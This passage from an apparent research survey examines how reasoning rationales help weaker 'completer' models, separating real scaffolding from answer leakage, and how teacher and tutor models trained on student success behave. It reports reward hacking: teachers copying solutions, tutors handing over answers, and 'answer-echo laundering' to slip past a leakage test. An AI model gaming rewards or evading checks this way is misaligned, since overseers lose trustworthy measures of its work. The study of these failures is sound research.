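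The results also depend on the monitor. With OLMo-3-7B and planted maths errors, the first-order score's correlation with precision fell from 0.68 to 0.37 after controlling for length, but its correlation with recall stayed above 0.8. With Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation with recall was −0.75, so this smallest monitor tended to miss more of the planted errors in rationales from the writers that had helped completers most. Neither monitor showed a clear link between the first-order score and precision on LSAT or GPQA after controlling for length.

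This mixed pattern fits Kirchner and colleagues' distinction between completeness and soundness. High precision is closer to completeness, and high recall is closer to soundness, which completer success doesn't measure.

### Reward models and training on the score

Roytburg and colleagues also compared the first-order score with the scores of three reward models. Two were general models trained on preferences between responses, and the third was Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM. On the problems that all twelve writers solved, the first-order score's correlations were −0.08 and −0.09 with the general models' scores and −0.05 with the PRM's.

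They conclude that reward models don't capture this kind of legibility. That is probably right for these three, but the result can't show whether the reward models or the first-order score is the better guide to quality. A low correlation is expected for the PRM because it checks for wrong steps. A correct solution should have few of them, so most of these rationales deserve similar scores.

One of the general models, Skywork, did correlate with the second-order score on the shared problems (+0.44). Since that score falls steeply with length, the correlation may only reflect a bias in Skywork toward shorter rationales.

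The paper proposes using weak completers to supply training rewards, with second-order measures as a check against cheating. The evidence on leakage doesn't cover this use, because none of the twelve reasoning models had trained on these scores. Under such a reward, a reasoning model could raise its score by stating its answer early or, as with RLTR, by adding text after it.

The entropy term would discourage a writer from always answering in the first line, but the writer could easily get around it. In the four-problem example, answering immediately gets a first-order score of 1 and a second-order score of 0. If training rewarded the sum of these scores, the writer could raise its total from 1 to 1.625 just by stating the bare answer at a different point in each rationale.

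## Following success and leakage through the same prefixes

Roytburg and colleagues ranked writers by averages over thousands of rationales. In *Reasoning that Travels* (May 2026), Cheng and colleagues instead located the points in each rationale where the correct answer first appears and where the completer first succeeds.

The experiment used three writers (Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B) and four weaker completers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each writer solved each problem once, so all the completers read the same rationales. A program split each rationale into ten segments of roughly equal length, usually at sentence boundaries. The first prefix is the first segment, the second is the first two, and so on up to the whole rationale. Each completer answered five times from each prefix, and its majority answer counted.

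| Benchmark | Task | Answer | Writers alone | Completers alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | Competition maths | Whole number from 0 to 999 | 70–84% | 16–46% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions in many subjects | One of ten options | 76–83% | 41–63% |
| ZebraLogic | Puzzles about who lives in which house | Completed grid | 80–96% | 8–62% |

With the complete rationale, the completers nearly matched the writers. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. A completer that only copied the last line would do about as well, so the shorter prefixes are more informative.

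### Two ways of answering

In force-answer mode, the program closes the reasoning after the prefix and adds a cue such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is", so the completer must answer immediately. In free-generation mode, the completer may continue reasoning before it receives the same cue. Forced answering measures what the completer can get from the prefix and its own knowledge without writing another step, while free generation also includes what it can work out by continuing the reasoning.

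Forced answering tends to undervalue early steps. *Thought Anchors* compares forced answering with resampling on 20 maths rationales by a 14-billion-parameter model. Forced answers changed most after sentences that performed calculations, but resampling gave more weight to planning and backtracking. If a solution needs a calculation that always comes late, forced answers will be wrong until then, however good the plan was. A low score from forced answering is therefore weak evidence that an early prefix is poor.

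Cheng and colleagues also identified the point at which each rationale revealed its answer. On AIME, a program searched for the correct number standing alone in the text. For the other two benchmarks, a DeepSeek model looked for the first segment that completed an explicit statement of the whole answer. The researchers instructed it not to solve the problem or combine clues from separate steps. They checked 50 examples from each of these benchmarks by hand and agreed with the model every time.

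### First successes on AIME

The figures below cover cases where the writer was right and the completer succeeded with at least one prefix.

| Benchmark | Forced first successes before the full answer appears | Free first successes before the full answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.11% |
| MMLU-Pro | 64.4% | Not reported |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of first successes under forced answering came in the segment where the answer appeared or later. When the same completers could keep reasoning, 88.11% of first successes came before that segment. In one example, the writer stated the answer 70% of the way through the rationale. No completer gave it before that point under forced answering, but several reached it earlier, at different points, when they could keep reasoning.

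The forced result looks like copying. With Qwen3-4B as the writer, the four completers' forced accuracy rose along almost the same curve, although on their own they scored from 16% to 46%. If they had been working out the answers, the better completers should have scored higher.

Small models readily copy a stated answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct arithmetic solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Copying may therefore explain less of larger completers' success.

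The segments are too coarse to show whether a completer succeeds because of clarity or leakage. In a rationale of 10,000 tokens, each segment has about 1,000, which is enough for both the decisive step and the answer. A completer that succeeded because of the step would look the same as one that copied the answer.

The number search can miss the answer or flag a coincidence, such as the 24 in p(4) = 24 − 6r. Lee, Lee and colleagues found the correct answer in the first fifth of 26.6% of rationales written by a model that wasn't given the answer, and some of those mentions may be coincidences too. Flagging the answer too early raises the 94.5% and lowers the 88.11%.

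The search can also miss an answer that the text nearly gives but doesn't state. AIME problems often ask for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. If a prefix gives the probability as 5/16, only an addition remains, but the number 21 may not appear. The search then classifies the prefix as answer-free, and a completer that adds 5 and 16 counts as succeeding before leakage.

The 88.11% may also include many problems that the completer could solve without help, since the paper doesn't describe excluding them. The completers solved 34% of the AIME problems alone on average, and the writers solved 77%, so the completer might have solved up to about 45% of the cases (34/77) anyway. Even if all of these count as early successes, about 78% of the other first successes came before the answer.

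Other evidence on free generation is mixed. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% of a stronger model's rationale could be enough to improve a weaker model's accuracy on AIME. This worked across model families, as GPT-OSS-20B's rationales helped Qwen3-0.6B.

Li and Goyal (2025) got much weaker results in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. They gave ten models the first 20% to 80% of stronger models' rationales for maths problems that the ten had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of hard problems, the average success rate was 26.7%, and 18.6% of the prefixes already contained the answer.

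The difference comes partly from the problems, because Cheng and colleagues didn't restrict theirs to the ones completers usually fail, and partly from the scoring. Li and Goyal average over prefixes, so a completer that succeeds with one prefix in four scores low, while Cheng and colleagues would still record its first success.

### Early successes by chance

Counting first successes gives luck many opportunities. Suppose the prefixes don't help at all and the completer gets each attempt right with probability 0.3. At least three of its five attempts will be right about 16% of the time. If the answer appears in the eighth segment, the completer has seven chances before then, and the probability of at least one lucky majority is

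1 − (1 − 0.163)⁷ ≈ 0.71.

Excluding problems the completer solves without a prefix would remove few of these cases, because this completer would fail without one about 84% of the time. Requiring a correct majority at two consecutive prefixes would help much more, reducing the probability from 71% to about 13%.

Cheng and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used agreement among completers to decide when a writer could stop. Under forced answering on AIME, they stopped at the first prefix where all four completers gave the same answer. The correct answer had already appeared in 66.89% of these cases. When the agreement had to last for two prefixes in a row, the figure was 91.67%.

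In practice, success rates also rise and fall along a rationale. Bachmann and colleagues ran 128 rollouts from each cut in models' own rationales and found many sharp drops, often where the model writing the rationale had started on an approach that didn't work. A completer can therefore succeed from one prefix and then fail from a longer one. A curve of success rates would show these later failures, which are lost if only the point of first success is recorded.

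### Prior knowledge on MMLU-Pro

On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of the forced first successes came before the rationale stated the answer. The most likely explanation is the completers' own knowledge. Their forced accuracy differed before they had read any of the rationale, and their ranking stayed roughly the same for most of its length, with accuracies converging only near the end. Many of these questions test knowledge, so a completer that remembers the relevant fact can choose the right option without a derivation. Some early successes are probably guesses, since there are only ten options.

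In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between tasks when they made DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B answer partway through their own rationales. On MMLU-Redux, which relies heavily on recall, the forced answers usually matched the model's final answer from the start. A separate model reading the text for signs of a conclusion could identify that answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, forced answers started near chance and improved gradually.

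Early success under forced answering is therefore not enough to show that a prefix leaks the answer, because the question may just have been easy for the completer. The baseline to subtract is the completer's success rate when forced to answer with no prefix, which should be higher for completers with more knowledge of the subject.

Cheng and colleagues don't try to separate the two influences under free generation on MMLU-Pro. The completers were already accurate there without a prefix, so the timing of their first success is weak evidence about the text.

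### Partial leakage on ZebraLogic

A ZebraLogic answer is a grid in which each cell assigns one value, such as a name or a type of phone, to one house. The DeepSeek model also recorded when each correct cell first appeared in the rationale. When the completers first succeeded, an average of 82.8% of these cells had appeared under forced answering, compared with 37.7% under free generation.

The forced figure is close to the share of cells needed to solve a puzzle by simple elimination. A puzzle with four houses and three attributes has 12 cells. Each value occurs exactly once, so three names in place determine the fourth. If the text gives three values for each attribute, a completer can fill in the whole grid from those nine cells (75%) without looking at the clues. The corresponding share is 80% with five houses and 83% with six. On many of these puzzles, the forced completers may have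 needed to do little more than fill the gaps by elimination, although this depends on which cells were missing.

At 37.7%, the text would supply only four or five of the 12 cells, and the completer would have to deduce most of the others. This average may understate the help needed, because the completers solved 26% of the puzzles alone. If 30% of the first successes needed no help and came before any cells had appeared, the rest came at about 54% on average, which is still well below the forced figure.

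These percentages show why sorting prefixes by whether they contain the answer isn't enough. Suppose the writer deduces from three clues that Alice lives in the second house. This deduction is progress, but it also reveals one twelfth of the answer. Deleting it to prevent leakage would remove the progress too. On AIME, an intermediate equation is usually not part of the answer, so progress is easier to distinguish from leakage.

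For a grid, it makes more sense to ask what the reasoning adds beyond the cells it states. Researchers could compare the completer's success when given the full prefix with its success when given only a list of the correct cells in that prefix. If the completer does equally well with the list, the surrounding explanation added nothing it could use. If it does better with the full prefix, the prefix probably contains other useful information, such as an assignment that the writer has ruled out.

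### Approaches and derivations

Cheng and colleagues then looked at what helps a completer before the answer appears. They took AIME cases where the completer failed without a prefix and later succeeded under free generation from a prefix that didn't contain the answer. This gave 494 prefixes, one for each first success. A DeepSeek model sorted them by their main contribution:

| Main contribution | Prefixes | Share |
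|---|---|---|
| Approach | 235 | 47.57% |
| Derivation | 234 | 47.37% |
| Mixed or unclear | 25 | 5.06% |

An approach sets up the solution. In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens, and whoever takes the last token wins. The prefix explains that a position is losing if both moves lead to winning positions for the opponent. The completer still has to find the pattern and count the losing positions.

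A derivation includes concrete progress. Another problem asks how many triples of non-negative integers add up to 300 and satisfy a second, more complicated equation. The prefix reduces that equation to

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000.

Together with a + b + c = 300, this gives (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers is 100. There are 201 triples with a = 100, and the same number with b = 100 and with c = 100. The triple (100, 100, 100) appears in all three groups, so the total is 3 × 201 − 2 = 601. The prefix removes much of the difficulty and comes fairly close to the answer, but it is still scaffolding because it doesn't contain 601 and leaves a factorization and a count to the completer.

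The even split is rough. When the researchers checked 50 labels by hand, they agreed with 42, and errors at that rate could easily hide a lead for either category. The labels also describe the whole prefix up to the first success, not the specific segment that led to it. A prefix with a derivation usually also contains an approach, which may have been what helped.

Nobody tested whether the 494 prefixes were clear or valid. A completer could have ignored a mistake in the prefix, corrected it or succeeded by chance. Even a real increase in success can come from a step that a person would barely notice. Bachmann and colleagues describe a small Qwen model working on a problem about walking speed and a coffee break. Setting up two equations and solving for the speed raised its chance of success only slightly, while substituting that speed to find the length of the break, which most people would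 find easier, raised it much more.

### Running both modes on one prefix

Researchers can apply the comparison to a single prefix by running the completer in both modes. There are four possible outcomes:

| Forced answer | Free generation | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The text gives or nearly gives the answer, or the completer already knew it | Force an answer with no prefix |
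| Wrong | Right | The completer did the remaining work, perhaps with help from the prefix | Let it reason with no prefix |
| Right | Wrong | The completer saw the answer but then rejected it, or made a lucky guess | Read the continuation |
| Wrong | Wrong | The prefix misled the completer or left too much work | Try a longer prefix or a stronger completer |

Li and Goyal found that models often went from right to wrong, rejecting a correct answer in the supplied text and moving to an incorrect line of reasoning. Scoring such a prefix only by free generation would miss that the prefix leaked the answer.

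Single attempts are too noisy, so each mode's success rate needs to be estimated from many rollouts and compared with that mode's rate without a prefix. Suppose that, without a prefix, a completer solves the polynomial problem 5% of the time when forced to answer immediately and 36% of the time when it can reason first. Adding the factored form of p(x) might raise these rates to 10% and 90%, and gains of 5 and 54 points would suggest scaffolding. Adding "The answer is 24" might raise them to 99% and 97%, and the 94-point gain in forced answering would reveal the leak.

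A small model is a good choice for the forced run. It can copy a stated answer, but it is less likely than a strong model to finish a prefix such as "6r + 24 − 6r" without writing out the steps, which would make a derivation look like leakage.

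## Teachers and tutors rewarded when a student model succeeds

The writers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment had to solve a problem before they could reveal its answer. Some systems instead show the explainer the solution, and others reward a tutor whenever its student succeeds. In both cases the easiest way to earn a high reward is to tell the student the answer, so the designers have to decide how much help to allow.

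### Explaining a solution the teacher has already seen

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give a teacher model a question and its worked solution, and train it to write the reasoning that connects them. Other models then train on this reasoning and have to solve new problems alone.

The teacher is the writer here, and a student model plays the part of the completer, although it never generates any text. The researchers feed it the question q, the explanation t and the solution s, and record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). The first part of the reward is

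solution term = avg log P_student(s | t, q) + α min log P_student(s | t, q),

where the average and the minimum run over the tokens of the solution. The minimum discourages the teacher from neglecting one hard token in a long solution.

A teacher could maximize this term by copying the solution into its explanation. To prevent that, Cetin and colleagues subtract a plausibility term, computed over the tokens of the explanation:

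plausibility term = avg KL(P_teacher(t | s, q) ‖ P_student(t | q)) + α max KL(P_teacher(t | s, q) ‖ P_student(t | q)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as the teacher favours tokens that the student finds unlikely. The teacher has seen the solution, but the student has seen only the question and the explanation so far. The full reward is

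reward = solution term − λ × plausibility term,

with λ = 3 and α = 0.01.

In the polynomial problem, suppose the teacher opens its explanation with the answer, giving "24" a probability of 0.9 where the student gives it 0.05. If we lump all other tokens together, the divergence is

0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.95) ≈ 2.38.

After "6r + 24 − 6r =", the student also gives 24 a high probability, so the divergence is close to zero. The teacher can therefore state the answer with almost no penalty once the reasoning has made it the likely next token.

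The penalty for one early leak is still fairly small. In a 1,000-token explanation that otherwise matches the student's predictions, it is 3 × (2.38/1000 + 0.01 × 2.38), or about 0.08. Suppose the leak raises the student's probability of 24 from 0.05 to 0.99. If the solution is just the number 24, the solution term rises by about 3.0, far more than the penalty. If 24 appears once in a written solution of 200 tokens, the term rises by at most 0.045, which is less than the penalty. Cetin and colleagues use written solutions, so their penalty probably works better than it would with bare answers.

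### Results with and without the plausibility term

The teacher started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on just under 17,000 maths and coding problems. The table compares students trained on its explanations with students trained on edited rationales from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Student | Source of explanations | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
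|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1, edited | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 7B | Teacher, full reward | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen 7B | Teacher, no minimum or maximum | 23.3 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 7B | Teacher, no plausibility term | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 32B | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1, edited | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
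| Qwen 32B | Teacher, full reward | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

Without the plausibility term, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its students did worse than the model they started from. Training on a student's success alone therefore produced the leakage that RLTR's reward only makes possible. The students took the final tests without the leaked text, so their results also show that it was bad teaching material.

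The lead over DeepSeek-R1 is less secure. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the teacher's advantage is one problem for each size of student, and each student tried each problem only once. Still, it is impressive that a 7-billion-parameter teacher did about as well as a model almost a hundred times larger.

Knowing the solution seems to matter less than the training objective. Cetin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model the ordinary way, to solve problems itself, and used its raw rationales to prepare a student for further reinforcement learning. That student averaged 38.6, compared with 50.5 for a student prepared with the new teacher's explanations.

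### Logical continuity and familiar wording

The plausibility term measures predictability, though Cetin and colleagues describe it as a check that the explanation continues logically from the student's point of view. It may penalize a valid but inventive step more than a conventional mistake, and it penalizes a familiar phrase only slightly, whether or not the phrase adds to the argument.

Their examples suggest that the term rewards both continuous reasoning and familiar wording. They looked at DeepSeek-R1 rationales that scored much lower than the teacher's explanations of the same problems. Some relied on a calculator, which leaves a gap because the student can't reproduce that step. Others included small jokes, such as a pun on "angle" in a trigonometry problem. A joke doesn't break the logic, so a low score for it reflects the wording.

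The student model used to compute the reward was a Qwen model that had already trained on edited DeepSeek-R1 rationales, which partly shaped which next sentences it rated as likely. The students in the table are also Qwen models, so the results don't show that the explanations would be equally easy for a model from another family to follow.

Two edits to the same explanation could separate the influence of style from that of continuity. One would rewrite it in an unfamiliar style while keeping every step, and the other would delete a necessary step while keeping the style. If the term mainly measures continuity, deleting the step should lower its value more than changing the style.

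Some evidence suggests that the combined reward tracks how well an explanation teaches. Before reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues generated 16 explanations per problem, sorted them by reward and trained a separate student on the explanations at each rank. The students' performance correlated with the rank of their explanations at over 0.89. This supports using the reward to choose training material, but we can't tell from it which property of the text made the difference.

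### Penalizing a tutor for revealing the solution

A tutor in conversation has more ways to leak than a teacher writing one explanation. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B tutor through conversations of up to 16 turns with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. Afterwards the student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. The tutor's reward was

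reward = share of correct attempts − λ if any judge rejects the conversation.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model judged each conversation twice for answer leakage and twice for helpfulness, and a single rejection triggered the penalty. The table shows the results as the penalty grew, with a different model, Gemma3-27B, judging leakage in the final test.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
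|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor usually gave the solution away. A penalty of λ = 0.5 removed most of this leakage and lowered student success by only about 5 points. With λ = 0.75, the tutor more than doubled the untrained tutor's effect while leaking about a third as often, so student success doesn't have to come from leakage. The trade-off isn't smooth, though. The tutor with λ = 1.25 beat the one with λ = 1.0 on both measures, which suggests that single training runs vary by several points.

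The size of the penalty has to make up for leaks the judge misses. Suppose the student succeeds 95% of the time after the tutor tells it the answer and 60% of the time after good hints. If the judge detects a leak with probability d, telling pays whenever

0.95 − dλ > 0.60, or d < 0.35/λ.

With λ = 0.5, telling the student the answer is worthwhile for the tutor unless the judge catches at least 70% of leaks. With λ = 1.5, that threshold falls to about 23%. A larger penalty also means the tutor loses more reward for each false alarm, which may lead it to say too little.

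Tutors with weak penalties also leaked the answer without stating it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give the example of a tutor asking "2+3=?", which does all the reasoning and leaves the student only to write the answer.

### Testing the student on a different problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (October 2026) argued in *The Assistance Dilemma* that the fault lies in the test. If the student repeats the same problem with the tutor's words in view, telling it the answer will always raise its score, and the penalty has to work against the main reward. They instead tested the student on a new problem with the same structure and replaced everything the tutor said with a placeholder, so that only the student's own turns remained.

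For example, the tutor might help the student find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the test would then ask for the sum of the prime factors of 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so remembering the answer doesn't help, but a method the student wrote down might. The tutor's reward starts from the student's normalized gain, which for an improvement is

normalized gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before).

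A rise from 0.25 to 0.40 gives a normalized gain of 0.20.

The new test removed most of the benefit of handing over the solution, but the tutor kept doing it. When Macina and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor on this reward alone, it handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. They concluded that training doesn't remove a habit that doesn't lower the tutor's reward. Their full method therefore adds two pass-or-fail gates, one for factual accuracy and one for handing over the solution. A conversation that fails either gate earns a fixed reward of −0.2. With the gates, the tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations. The normalized gain was 0.25 with the gates and 0.23 without them, a difference well within the uncertainty.

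The handover gate rejects a conversation if the tutor does any of the following:

- states the final answer before the student does
- names the key method, formula or substitution before the student has attempted anything
- lays out the whole solution, leaving the student only arithmetic.

The gate treats a hint the same way whether it is phrased as a question or a statement. For example, a tutor that asks what the student gets after factoring out x has already chosen the method. The tutor may name a method once the student has made an attempt.

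Hiding the tutor's words also created a loophole. During development, tutors told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it, so the answer appeared in the student's turn, which the test didn't hide. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering", and their accuracy gate also rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student should write.

The gates reduce handovers but don't eliminate them. The three smaller trained tutors still failed the handover test in 25% to 32% of conversations. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, failed in 9%, the same share as before training. The comparison with and without gates used only one training run per condition, at the smallest model size.

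Student success was a poor way to rank these tutors. Two older models gave away the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations but still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for the competent tutors. Macina and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts.

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured how much students improve without a teacher. On olympiad maths problems, students that could revise their work up to ten times without feedback improved by an average of 20.7 points, compared with 36.9 points with the best available teacher for each student. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require a teacher. The base success for a conversation should be the student's success when it gets the same number of attempts alone.

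### Limiting how predictable the answer may become

A numerical test can replace the judge's verdict. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* penalizes its question rewriter, described earlier, when a rewrite lowers the answer's perplexity by more than a factor of 5.

One of the paper's examples asks how many real roots p(p(x)) = 0 has when p(x) = x³ − 3x + 1. The answer is 7, with a perplexity of 35.81 under the original question. Adding "The answer equals 2³ − 1" lowers this to 2.05, so the ratio is

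35.81 / 2.05 ≈ 17.5,

and the penalty applies, although the digit 7 never appears. By contrast, rewriting "What is 1+1?" as a request for the sum of 1 and 1 gives 1.26 / 1.08 ≈ 1.17. The answer was already easy to predict, so the harmless new wording passes.

But real progress also makes the answer more predictable. The table applies the test to the polynomial problem, using invented probabilities. It treats 24 as a single token, so the perplexity of 24 is one divided by its probability. The last column applies Macina and colleagues' handover rules to a tutor that opens with the same help.

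| Help given | Probability of 24 | Perplexity ratio | Perplexity test (limit 5) | Handover gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 | – | – |
| Advice to factor p(x) using its known roots | 7% | 1.4 | Allowed | Rejected |
| The factored form | 10% | 2 | Allowed | Rejected |
| p(0) = 6r and p(4) = 24 − 6r | 80% | 16 | Penalized | Rejected |
| "The answer is 24" | 99% | 19.8 | Penalized | Rejected |

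With a limit of 5, the test treats the two equations like a stated answer, even though they contain most of the useful work. A limit of 18 would allow them, but it would also allow "The answer equals 2³ − 1". In a benchmark with leaks planted in rewritten questions, a limit of 5 caught 87% of them and a limit of 10 caught 50%. No single limit separates derivations from leaks, because both can change the answer's probability by the same amount.

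The test can also miss an explicit leak. If the judge model already gives the answer a probability of 25%, as it might on a question with four options, the ratio can never exceed 4, so the rewriter could state the answer without penalty. The maths problems used in training mostly avoid this, but the same limit would be unsafe for multiple-choice questions.

### Where the methods draw the line

These approaches differ most in how they treat hints that name a solution method. The question rewriter learned to add the repeating pattern of the powers of i to a question about i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, which counts as a success if the only goal is for the solver to be right. Macina and colleagues' gate would reject the same hint if a tutor offered it before the student tried anything, because choosing the method is part of what the student should learn. The 2025 tutor's leakage penalty targets the solution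 itself, so a hint about the method could pass. Cetin and colleagues set no boundary, and instead penalize their teacher in proportion to how unexpected each token is.

Measured leakage can vary greatly with the definition and the judge. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the solution in 29.3% of conversations, while Macina and colleagues reported 93% for the same model. Macina and colleagues also found 83% for their version of the 2025 tutor, while the versions trained with a penalty had scored between about 3% and 25% in the original tests. The later study used stricter rules, a different judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and longer conversations, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Leakage rates from different studies therefore shouldn't be compared.

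The way the judges' votes are combined also affects how many leaks are caught and how many acceptable conversations are rejected. Suppose each judgement misses a real leak 30% of the time and wrongly rejects an acceptable conversation 10% of the time, with independent errors. Under the 2025 rule, the two leakage judgements would catch 91% of leaks, but all four judgements together would reject 34% of acceptable conversations. In the 2026 training, each gate took a majority of three votes. The leakage gate would catch 78% of leaks, and the two gates together would reject about 6% of acceptable conversations.

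Asking a judge three times and taking a vote doesn't correct errors it makes consistently, such as mistaking a leading question for a good hint. People would need to label a sample of conversations, including borderline hints, to find out how often the judge makes this mistake.

### Rationales written with the answer in view

Knowing the answer can lead a writer to produce a worse rationale, even if the rationale ends correctly. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues isolated this effect by having Qwen3-8B write two rationales for each of 935 maths problems. They gave it only the question for one rationale, and for the other they added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They kept only rationales with correct final answers and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

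The copy trained on ordinary rationales scored 95.1% on MATH-500, almost the same as the original model's 95.2%. The copy trained on rationales written towards a known answer scored 78.9%, a loss of 16.2 points. On 60 AIME problems, the loss was about 27 points. Training on ordinary rationales cut to the same length as the ones written towards a known answer gave 95.0% on MATH-500, so length doesn't explain the loss.

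The researchers calculated an answer-first rate, the share of rationales that first mention the correct answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. The rate was 26.6% for ordinary rationales and 47.4% for those written towards the answer.

The instruction to derive the solution first and reveal the answer only at the end caused most of the drop in student scores. When the model could see the answer, the resulting students scored 90.7% with this instruction, compared with 93.7% and 94.3% with two neutral instructions.

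The students trained on the damaged rationales learned the same pattern. When they solved new problems without being shown the answer, their answer-first rate was 48.7%, compared with 36.5% for the other students. They also failed to produce a readable answer within the length limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the others.

Lee, Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to a mismatch between two distributions. The writer samples from P(rationale | question, answer), but a student facing a new problem has to sample from P(rationale | question). Cetin and colleagues' plausibility term penalizes almost exactly this gap. That could be why their students improved even though the teacher had seen every solution, and why they got worse without the term. Their 7-billion-parameter student also started at 74.2% on MATH-500, which left it much more room to improve than Qwen3-8B had.

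This makes completer success a risky way to choose training data. A completer would probably do well with rationales that state the right answer early, and a filter for correct final answers would keep them all. Even a moderate share of such rationales can lower the trained model's accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues added answer-guided rationales for the problems Qwen3-8B had failed to solve. These rationales made up 45.8% of the training set, and MATH-500 accuracy fell from 95.2% to 91.2%, a worse result than leaving those problems out would have given.

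The rise in the answer-first rate could serve as a warning before any training. Across the first four models, it correlated at 0.96 with the loss in accuracy, but with only four models the standard 95% interval runs from about zero to almost one. With eight models the correlation was again 0.96, and the interval narrowed to between 0.79 and 0.99.

The predictions for later models were also fairly accurate. The researchers predicted a loss of 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B and observed 17.6. They predicted 24.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and observed 29.8. They excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both trained copies scored below 5%. That model had the largest rise in the answer-first rate, 45.5 points, so the relationship remains untested for models most inclined to state the answer early.

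## Rationales with the answer removed or an error inserted

Editing a rationale and rerunning the completer directly tests what the completer takes from the text. Of two 2026 studies that did this, one deleted the stated answers and the other had the writers insert errors.

### Deleting the stated answer

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's rationale leads other models to the same answer. They used five reasoning models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and 100 medical calculation questions from MedCalc-Bench. Before passing a rationale on, they had OpenAI's o4-mini delete every sentence that directly stated the answer and leave the rest unchanged.

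Sharing a rationale still raised the average agreement between two models from 25% to 66%. The table shows how the deletion affected accuracy when GPT-OSS-20B wrote the rationales.

| Completer | No rationale | Answers deleted | Full rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRR-1.5B | 10% | 26% | 39% |
| OpenT-7B | 18% | 44% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| DAPO-32B | 38% | 44% | 39% |

The smallest completer lost 13 of the 29 points it had gained, so nearly half of its gain depended on the stated answer. The other three did about as well without the stated answer. With only 100 questions, differences of a few points could easily be noise.

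This doesn't show that the larger completers had much reasoning left to do, because the deletion leaves in the working that determines the answer. Suppose a question asks for the body mass index of a patient who weighs 81 kg and is 1.80 m tall. The rationale gives the formula, fills it in as 81 / 1.80² and states the result, 25. With the last sentence gone, any completer that can do the arithmetic will still answer 25. A stricter filter would have to delete the filled-in formula too, but that would remove most of the reasoning, which is choosing the formula and finding the right numbers.

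### Agreement on wrong answers

Working can fix a wrong answer just as firmly. If the writer misreads the height as 1.70 m, the completers will agree on 28.

Pal and colleagues count two models giving the same wrong answer as agreement, and this must have happened often. None of the shared rationales raised the five models' average accuracy above 41%. Two models can agree on the right answer only when both are right, so right answers can account for at most 41 points of the 66% agreement, and wrong answers must account for at least 25.

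A weak writer could also mislead stronger completers. NRR-1.5B scored 13% with its own rationales. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 45% with no rationale to 24% when it received NRR-1.5B's rationales with the answers deleted. DAPO-32B's accuracy fell from 38% to 34% with the answers deleted, and to 29% with them left in.

Agreement can rise during training without the completers becoming more accurate. Reinforcement learning raised a DeepSeek model's own accuracy, and the agreement score for its rationales rose from 0.11 to 0.39, but the completers' average accuracy with those rationales stayed near 0.30. With Llama-3.2-3B as the writer, agreement rose from 0.25 to 0.46 and accuracy from 0.25 to 0.44. Completer success, which counts only right answers, would have risen for Llama but barely changed for DeepSeek.

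### Clarity ratings and familiar wording

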